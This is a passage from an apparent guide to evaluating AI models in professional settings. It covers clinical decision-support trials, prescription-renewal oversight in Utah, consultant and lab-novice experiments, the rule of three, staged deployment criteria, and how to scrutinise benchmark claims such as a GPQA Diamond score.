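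The same clinicians often ignored good advice. The reviewers had safety concerns about the initial notes from 547 visits, but using the software reduced a risk in only 118. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a professional will filter out the bad advice and keep the good. She can measure how often supervisors catch bad advice by adding drafts with deliberate errors to their queue, as long as the system blocks those drafts from reaching patients.

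Utah has a formal procedure for supervising AI systems that renew existing prescriptions. The state's Department of Commerce requires a physician to review the first 250 requests to one company, Legion, before any prescription goes to a pharmacy. The system must agree with the physicians more than 98% of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after the prescriptions are sent, and agreement must exceed 99%. The system can't change doses or prescribe controlled substances, and it must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects pregnancy, suicidality or a severe side effect.

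Another company, Doctronic, has to pass a review of its first 250 decisions in each class of drugs, according to Medical Economics (2026). Separate reviews make sense because a system that handles cholesterol drugs well may still make mistakes with blood thinners. Utah's medical board worried that the system would authorise refills without oversight. In response, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) states that a physician approves every renewal in the first phase.

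Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. That rate would not meet the standard set for Legion. But a disagreement about whether a patient should have a blood test first is not a severe error, and a physician who approves every renewal without reviewing it will agree 100% of the time. Agreement should therefore be only one of the conditions for giving a system more freedom.

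### Controlled trials in Kenyan clinics

Penda's later software, AI Consult, automatically checks the clinician's notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert but can still reject the advice. The software used GPT-4o. Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer rather than a physician. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship.

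*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics to clinicians with and without AI decision-support software. Penda gave the software to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. Independent physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. Clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

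For the first month, clinicians who could see the software's red alerts left almost as many problems uncorrected as those who couldn't. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't. The model was the same throughout, but a trial that ended after the first month would have found no clear reduction in diagnostic or treatment errors.

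The evidence for lower error rates has two weaknesses. The physicians agreed only modestly about which visits contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. They also judged the visits from notes, and the software encouraged clinicians to write longer ones. If clinicians in both groups examined a child's ears but recorded it only when the software prompted them, the physicians would mistake better documentation for better care. OpenAI, whose model the software used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

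Patients' own reports were inconclusive. When called about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the software group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 40% of patients answered the call.

A later trial, whose authors again included Penda staff, was designed to measure what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the software and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Research assistants who didn't know which clinicians had the software phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and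 physicians judged the reported events.

| Outcome | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Median patient satisfaction | 4 | 4 |

After allowing for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the software reduced the odds of treatment failure by 23%. The plausible range ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial didn't show a benefit. The raw failure rate was higher with the software, and the adjustment reversed this, perhaps because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

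This result is consistent with the earlier study. About 98% of patients recovered without a treatment failure, so there was little room for improvement. If failures had fallen by 16%, as diagnostic errors did, there would have been only about three fewer per 1,000 patients. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and a later calculation suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. They did find that clinicians with the software wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

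The clinicians' responses to red alerts may also have limited the benefit. Physicians reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20% and partly in 57%. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in 28% of cases. Penda offered no extra incentives to use the software during this trial, unlike in the earlier study.

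### Choosing outcomes a non-specialist can read

A non-specialist can understand the number of patients who died or went to hospital much more easily than a physician's rating of a diagnosis. However, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that many things besides the model affect these outcomes. The physician's rating is closer to what the model does but further from what patients care about. Many researchers report only the measures that are easier to collect. Only five of the 11 studies reviewed in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reported outcomes for patients.

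A trial should have at least one outcome that specialists judge and one that the evaluator can count. For the primary care model, physicians could rate a sample of visits for errors, while the evaluator counts hospital admissions and unplanned return visits for all patients. The evaluator needs to choose the main outcome before the trial starts, because with 20 outcomes and no real effect on any of them, one would be expected to look significant by chance.

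Some outcomes that seem easy to interpret can mislead. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than after receiving only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patients may have been satisfied because they got the antibiotic they wanted. An evaluator who counted not going to another clinic as a success would have scored inappropriate prescribing as better care.

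Errors in opposite directions also need to be counted separately. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* notes that telling a patient to wait when the case is urgent can be fatal, while sending someone to hospital unnecessarily mostly wastes resources. If a model made ten fewer unnecessary referrals but missed two more heart attacks, its combined error count would fall by eight, hiding the increase in missed heart attacks.

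### Consultants and business advice

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which some of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group had access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks involved in developing and selling a new shoe, those with access completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher than those without it. Consultants who had scored below average beforehand gained the most.

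The researchers designed another task that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong. The consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, and the interviews contained details that changed what the figures meant. About 84% of consultants without GPT-4 reached the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those with it. As with the warehouse task, a polished recommendation could be based on a misreading of the client's files.

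GPT-4 is now several generations old, so neither result is a good estimate for a current model. The experiment still shows why an average can mislead. A firm that tested only the shoe tasks might have introduced GPT-4 everywhere, including for work where it made experienced consultants less accurate. The tasks were also simulated, so the experiment didn't measure whether clients made more money.

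In a later field experiment, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. On average, the adviser did not change revenue and profit over the following months. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better with the adviser, but those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

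The struggling owners had brought the adviser harder problems than the other group had. They may also have been less able to tell good advice from bad, as the people in the Oxford trial were. This result is the opposite of the one in the shoe tasks, where the weaker performers gained most. A consulting firm should therefore report results for junior and senior staff separately, and a client without a consultant shouldn't assume that a model will help him as much as it helps consultants.

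Most firms have too few projects for a trial to show whether the model affects profits, which also depend on many other things. A firm could still randomly choose which of its next 60 projects use the model, then compare the two groups on hours worked, mistakes a partner finds before delivery, and the number of times clients send work back.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people do laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

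Four of the 77 people who could use models (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% with only the internet. They expected models to more than double the success rate, and they underestimated how hard the tasks would be for both groups.

With only nine successes in total, the trial couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The other results were somewhat more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the steps of most tasks. When the researchers combined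 all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The participants used models available in mid-2025, so the trial can't show how much newer ones would help, but it helps explain the gap between knowledge tests and practical work. Experts write the questions in most biology tests and use the right technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because videos can show things instead of only describing them. Participants who used the models more didn't succeed more often.

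Someone testing a model for professional chemists shouldn't rely on this trial, because chemists would ask better questions and catch more mistakes. The tester would need a separate trial in which chemists attempt a set of new syntheses with and without the model, and a technician who doesn't know which products were made with its help measures the yield and purity of each one.

### Whether checking the work uses up the time saved

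A model can produce good work and still save very little time. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated this for GDPval's tasks. In their "try it, then fix it" approach, a professional has the model do the task, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the task herself. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the time the model takes, *R* the time to review its work, *w* the share of its work that is good enough, and *H* the time the professional needs without the model. The averages for GPT-5 were about 4.5 minutes for *M*, 109 minutes for *R* and 404 minutes for *H*. The researchers used GPT-5's 39% win rate against professionals for *w*. The expected time is then

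4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it would save her only 44 minutes, cutting the job from 404 minutes to 360. That is a speed-up of about 1.12.

| Share of the model's work that is good enough | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 467 minutes | 0.87 |
| 28% | 404 minutes | 1.00 |
| 39% | 360 minutes | 1.12 |
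| 80% | 194 minutes | 2.08 |
| 100% | 113.5 minutes | 3.56 |

Even a model whose work was always good enough would make her only about 3.6 times as fast, because she would still spend 109 minutes checking. Beyond that, only quicker checking can save much more time. Organisations will be tempted to skip the review, and a non-specialist can tell when that is safe only by measuring how often reviewers find serious problems.

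The 39% is probably too strict. Experts considered nearly half of GPT-5's losing work usable though weaker than the professional's, and a busy client might accept it. The researchers also note that a reviewer would get faster with practice. But the formula assumes that a reviewer always recognises bad work, and it leaves out the damage severe errors cause.

That cost can wipe out the saving. On the same assumptions, the average cost of a task falls from $361 to $307, a saving of $54. Suppose one task in 200 ends in a severe error that the reviewer misses and that a professional working alone wouldn't have made. If such an error costs more than 200 × $54, or $10,800, the organisation loses money by using the model. Closing the wrong warehouse costs about a hundred times that in the first year.

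An organisation can replace these averages with its own figures during supervised use. It needs to record how long professionals spend checking each piece of work, how often they redo it and how long the task used to take.

### The rule of three

A model can complete a trial without a severe error and still make one later. If its severe error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the formula used earlier for missed emergencies. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is very close to 3 ÷ *n*, so an evaluator can use 3 ÷ *n* as an approximate upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence. This shortcut is called the rule of three. After 300 cases without a severe error, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%.

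| Cases without a severe error | The true rate could still be as high as | Severe errors in 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

AMIE's 98 conversations without a safety stop are compatible with a true safety-stop rate of about 3%. Utah's 250 reviewed renewals could all be free of severe errors even if the true error rate were 1.2%. One severe error in *n* cases raises the upper limit on the true rate to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so one in 300 is compatible with a rate of almost 1.6%.

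The rule applies only to cases where the failure being tested for could occur. If hidden emergencies make up 2% of a family doctor's work, 300 consecutive patients will include about six. A model that catches all six could still miss up to 39% of hidden emergencies in general. (The shortcut would give 50%, but it is inaccurate for very small numbers.) An evaluator who needs evidence about emergencies has to collect cases from several clinics or keep using simulated ones.

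The people who count errors must also be able to recognise them. Before the physicians' review of its first version, Penda audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. By the rule of three, the true rate should have been below about 3%, but the reviewing physicians later found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. At that rate, Penda's audit would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference, so probably either Penda's staff were more lenient or the audited advice was of a different kind. For major safety concerns, which affected 2.5% of visits, the chance of finding none is about 8%, so luck could explain that result.

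### When to widen or stop use

An organisation should write down its conditions for each stage before the model starts work, because people who have spent months introducing a system will find reasons to keep it. There is no standard set of conditions to copy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals introduce AI, found that silent running is not yet standardised and found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor or retire models.

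The table gives an example for a clinic that wants a model to renew prescriptions. Its physicians have decided that the model must make no more than one severe error in 1,000 decisions before it can act without approval.

| Stage | Widen use when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running, 300 requests | There are no severe errors, and the model agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other | There are two severe errors, or records are missing for more than 5% of requests |
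| Supervised use, 2,700 requests | There are still no severe errors in the model's decisions, and supervisors catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors | A severe error reaches a patient, or supervisors miss more than two planted errors |
| Controlled trial, with physicians still approving every renewal | The results rule out the largest increase in harm that the clinic would accept, and the time saved is worth the cost | An independent safety group finds more serious harm than chance would explain |
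| Renewals without approval, one class of drugs at a time | A random sample of 100 decisions a month shows no new kind of error | The sample or a complaint reveals a severe error, or the model, its instructions or the record system changes |

The limit is two severe errors because a model with a true rate of exactly one in 1,000 would make two or more in 300 cases only about 4% of the time. It would make at least one about 26% of the time, so a single error is a reason to investigate and extend the silent stage, but it doesn't prove that the model's rate is above one in 1,000. The first two stages have 3,000 requests between them because the rule of three requires that many cases without a severe error for a limit of 0.1%. With one severe error, the clinic would need about 4,750 cases.

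Someone outside the project should have the authority to stop it. In the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. A small clinic can give this job to a physician from another practice who does not benefit if the model succeeds.

The clinic should return to silent running whenever the model changes, even if the supplier describes the new version as better. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the version they tested, and the 3,000 clean cases would likewise apply only to the old model. The contract should therefore require the supplier to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available until the new one has passed.

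## Reading a published expert-level result from outside the field

Most people who read that a model is "PhD-level" or "better than doctors" will never test it themselves. They have a headline, a number and perhaps a paper written for specialists. They can still check a good deal, because many weaknesses in such claims come from how people built and ran the test, and readers can find those without knowing chemistry or medicine.

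### Eight questions to put to the claim

The order of these questions matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless. If a model was only tested on an exam, a claim about patient care fails at the first question, however careful the grading was.

1. What did the model have to do? Find a real question from the test and read it. "Diagnosis" can mean choosing one of four options or questioning a patient.
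2. Who wrote the questions, and who checked them? Look for the number of people, their qualifications, and whether the checkers answered without seeing the key. Close reading helps here. OpenAI writes of one of its science tests that all the experts behind the research questions hold a relevant PhD, and then lists doctoral candidates among them, who normally don't have one yet.
3. Who were the humans? Find out their branch of the field, how many there were, what they were allowed to look up, and whether they answered the same questions as the model.
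4. How did someone grade the answers? Even multiple-choice grading can fail. In early runs of their medical tests, Warner and colleagues noticed that models lost marks for correct answers in the wrong format. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) counts such grading faults as a third kind of invalid question, alongside ambiguous wording and wrong keys.
5. Was the test public before the model's training? Compare the date of the test with the model's release date.
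6. How much help did the model have? This includes worked examples in the prompt, web search, software, repeated attempts and extra time to reason.
7. Who ran the test, and has anyone else got the same result?
8. What is missing? Common omissions are the number of runs, the margin of error, results by subject and a count of severe errors.

### OpenAI's 96% on GPQA Diamond

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. Because people with PhDs wrote many of the questions, a reader could easily conclude from this score that Astra is PhD-level, though OpenAI doesn't draw that conclusion in the announcement.

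Each *GPQA Diamond* question gives the model four options to choose from. In a sample question on Vals AI's page for the benchmark, a chemist leaving the lab complains that "my compounds are on top of each other". The correct answer is that the compounds have similar polarities, which makes them hard to separate. A model can learn this from text, without the lab experience a chemist would have.

GPQA's questions were better written and checked than usual. Because experts checked them, the Diamond subset should have fewer wrong answer keys than a test built by keeping whichever questions models get wrong.

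The human comparison is much weaker. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page reports that PhD experts score 65% on the 198 questions, but according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), that figure belongs to the full set of 448. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) gives the experts' score on Diamond as 81.3%, but questions were chosen for Diamond partly because those same experts answered them correctly, so this figure is probably too high. Neither number supports a claim that Astra beats PhD chemists by a particular margin.

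A program grades each answer by comparing the chosen letter with the key. The test has been public since 2023, well before Astra's release. OpenAI ran it, and according to a note under the tables, each score is the best result among settings that let the model reason for different lengths of time. Artificial Analysis ran the test separately and got 96.3% at one setting and 96.1% at another, so there is little reason to doubt the number itself. OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it made, a margin of error or separate results for chemistry.

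### The margin of error

A score of 96.0% on 198 questions means 190 right answers and 8 wrong. On another 198 questions of the same kind, Astra might have got a few more or fewer right, and a confidence interval shows roughly how many.

The usual formula for a 95% interval takes the score and adds or subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 93.2% to 98.7%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this works badly on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets everything right, the formula even gives a margin of zero. They recommend the Wilson interval among other methods, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends it for questions marked right or wrong. For *k* right answers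 out of *n*, the 95% Wilson interval is

(*k* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*k*(*n* − *k*) ÷ *n* + 0.96)) ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

For Astra this is (191.92 ± 5.76) ÷ 201.84, or 92.2% to 97.9%.

According to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, only 93 of the 198 questions are about chemistry, while 86 are about physics and 19 about biology. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the announcement which subjects the eight mistakes were in, so the table shows three possibilities.

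| Questions | Right answers | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 190 of 198 | 96.0% | 92.2–97.9% |
| Chemistry, if it has its share of the mistakes | 89 of 93 | 95.7% | 89.5–98.3% |
| Chemistry, if it has all eight mistakes | 85 of 93 | 91.4% | 83.9–95.6% |
| Chemistry, if it has none | 93 of 93 | 100% | 96.0–100% |

The third row is more plausible than it looks, because the reasoning models of early 2025 scored more than 25 percentage points higher in physics than in the other two subjects. But even in the worst case, the model would have answered 85 of the 93 chemistry questions correctly, so the missing breakdown by subject could not reveal a very low chemistry score.

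The interval also covers less than people tend to assume. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses "benchmark accuracy" to mean performance on a fixed set of questions. On these 198 questions, the only uncertainty is how much Astra's answers vary between runs. The Wilson interval applies to accuracy on other questions that someone might have written and selected in the same way. It doesn't cover chemistry in general, because nobody drew the questions at random from chemists' work.

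### How many of the questions are faulty

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) statistically screened a large collection of tests for suspicious answer keys and flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it included. On such questions, weak models answered almost at random, while stronger ones tended to choose the same option, which the key marked wrong. A bad key would produce this pattern, but so would a cleverly written wrong option. The researchers treated all the GPQA keys as correct because non-experts can't check them, so 6 out of 165 is not an error rate.

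If all six answer keys were faulty and the remaining questions were similar, about seven of the 198 questions would be faulty, and a perfect chemist would score about 96%. Faulty questions could then account for nearly all of Astra's apparent mistakes. If none of the six keys were faulty, all of those apparent mistakes could be real.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that an answer key deserves attention when models agree on a different answer. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 medical questions without seeing any model's answers. All twelve tested models had missed 94 of these questions with at least eight giving the same answer, and the audit found fault with 59 of those 94. An auditing model may share other models' errors, so clinicians still need to review these questions. Because the audit concentrated on questions that models missed or disagreed about,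 its total of 125 flagged questions out of 612 is a poor guide to how common faults are in an ordinary medical test.

An outsider can sometimes use a calculator to find a problem. Vals AI's prompt for GPQA includes five worked examples from the original paper. In one of them, a chemist adds potassium permanganate to a solution that contains equal amounts of iron and bromide. One unit of permanganate reacts with five units of either. In the explanation, though, the iron uses 25 ml and the bromide 10 ml. From the concentrations in the question, I get 10 ml for each.

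The worked example is wrong unless a chemist can supply a reason that the explanation leaves out. It may not be one of the 198 scored questions, but it is worth showing to an expert.

### Saturation, contamination and selective reporting

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it can no longer separate them. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test came out. By September 2026, the 15 highest scores on Vals AI's list were within three points of each other, and the company had stopped running the test on new models. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores 1.4 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of about three questions. Even if those were the only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, chance alone would give all three to the same model a quarter of the time. The score is therefore no reason to prefer Astra for chemistry.

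Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in the model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. OpenAI raised this possibility about its own cybersecurity results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known software vulnerabilities, but 39.0% on a new version that OpenAI built from vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Contamination would produce such a drop, but the drop doesn't prove contamination, because the new version has only 20 vulnerabilities and OpenAI notes that some may be impossible to exploit fully under the test's rules.

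The announcement includes no equivalent for GPQA Diamond, so a reader can't tell how much of the 96% score comes from memorisation. New or secret questions are the best protection against this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

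Selective reporting means publishing the better results and leaving out the others. Reporting a model's best score across effort settings is a mild and openly stated form of it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of ten of the 198 questions correctly, and it takes the test once at each of five settings. Even if effort makes no difference, its best score will be about 0.9 percentage points above its average.

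Epoch AI looked for exaggeration in eight GPQA Diamond scores for models released between 2023 and 2025, and found no significant difference from its own runs. This makes large exaggerations unlikely, but Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so it could easily have missed a small one. The models' developers reported seven of the eight scores, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch's. The average gap across the seven was 1.1 points. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

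The choice of tests can matter more than a point or two in a score. OpenAI published some unflattering results, including a score on Humanity's Last Exam well below those of Anthropic's models. But the announcement's tables leave out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. A company can omit a test for many reasons, so this doesn't show that Astra did badly. The tables include other tests of professional work, such as OpenAI's internal design and data science tasks, but they give no human professionals' scores to compare with Astra's.

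### What the score says about a working chemist

A cautious reader could write that GPT-6 Astra chose the answer marked correct for about 190 of 198 difficult science questions, 93 of them in chemistry. That is good evidence that the model has broad graduate-level knowledge and can apply it to short problems that contain all the necessary facts. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the model may have seen the questions in training.

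The score doesn't show that Astra could do a chemist's job, which also includes choosing research problems and doing laboratory work. *Beyond Benchmarks* points out that an average can't predict how a model will handle a single case. The score also doesn't show whether any of the eight wrong answers would have been dangerous in a laboratory.

According to the same announcement, Astra scored 49.3% on MedChemBench, OpenAI's internal test of medicinal chemistry. The announcement gives no human baseline for that test, so this figure is also hard to interpret, and it doesn't mean that Astra is half as good as a medicinal chemist. But the gap between the two scores is a reason not to read 96% as "knows nearly all of chemistry".

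### What specialists noticed in a medical comparison

Some journals publish peer reviews, which show what experts object to in a claim. *Nature Medicine* published them for the 2026 paper *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The *Peer Review File* contains two reviewers' reports and the replies from Krithik Vishwanath and his co-authors.

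The first version compared two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test had 500 medical exam questions and 500 HealthBench conversations, and the general-purpose models did better.

An outsider with the eight questions could have found several of the reviewers' objections. OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model was the only grader, and another OpenAI model was among the top performers. Both sets of test questions were public. The researchers typed questions for the clinical tools into a browser but sent them to the general models through a programming interface, so hidden instructions and length limits could have differed.

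Other objections depended on knowing how clinicians work. The clinical tools had lost marks for communication, and one reviewer asked whether the test was judging how well the tools communicated with patients, when their users are health professionals. The other pointed out that these tools are for looking things up, while the test required a complete answer in a single turn. This reviewer also objected that there was no analysis of harmful recommendations or of whether a system declined to answer when it should. One of the two reviewers knew of a safety test, NOHARM, on which a specialised medical model had narrowly beaten the general ones.

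Vishwanath and colleagues replied with a new test of 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Newer versions of the general models averaged 3.52 to 3.62. OpenEvidence averaged 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17, slightly below the 3.27 for the free AI summaries in Google Search. The communication scale now specified clarity for clinicians, and OpenEvidence still came last on it.

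The authors responded to the browser problem by saying that the clinical tools have no programming interface. They declined to make all the answers the same length because length and layout affect how useful an answer is to a doctor. Both replies are reasonable, but the first explains the difference in conditions without removing it.

The paper describes the physicians' agreement as strong, and all twelve ranked the general models above the clinical tools. But their agreement on individual answers was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10 to 0.20). Both results can hold because each physician graded about 25 answers per system, and averaging those grades removes much of the noise. The study is therefore better evidence about which systems did well overall than about whether any particular answer was good.

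Two other details could affect the result, and neither reviewer raised them. The questions came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a general chatbot, so they may be the kind that general chatbots answer well. UpToDate also refused 19% of the questions, while the general models refused 1–3%. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate's other answers averaged about 3.68, which is as good as the best general model's average. A doctor might prefer a tool that refuses more often, so the average alone doesn't show which is better.

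In the second round, a reviewer asked for a proper classification of errors. The authors sorted the physicians' optional notes on low-scoring answers and found 33 mentions of missing safety-critical information, 12 of them about OpenEvidence. The authors had earlier reported no significant difference between systems in harmful content, but 100 questions are too few to show that the systems are equally safe.

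The reviewers also disagreed with each other. One thought the original flaws were too deep to fix with incremental revisions, while the other thought the result was important to publish and mainly wanted more discussion of its limits. Reading only one of the reviews would have given a very different impression of the paper.

### Questions for a 30-minute call with an expert

The reader should choose an expert from the right branch of the field who has no stake in the model. A day before their call, she should send him the exact claim, five test questions with their answer keys, and a short description of the grading. She should ask him to answer the questions before he looks at the keys.

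1. Do you disagree with any of these keys, or could a competent colleague defend another answer?
2. How much of your working week involves problems like these?
3. Are the people in the human comparison the ones you would ask to do this work, and did they have what you would normally have on your desk?
4. Which mistake in this kind of work would do the most harm, and would this grading catch it?
5. Would a good answer in your field ever lose marks here, for example because it was short or because it declined to answer?
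6. Which test or result would people in your field expect to see that isn't here?
7. What would you need to see before you let the model do this work without checking it?
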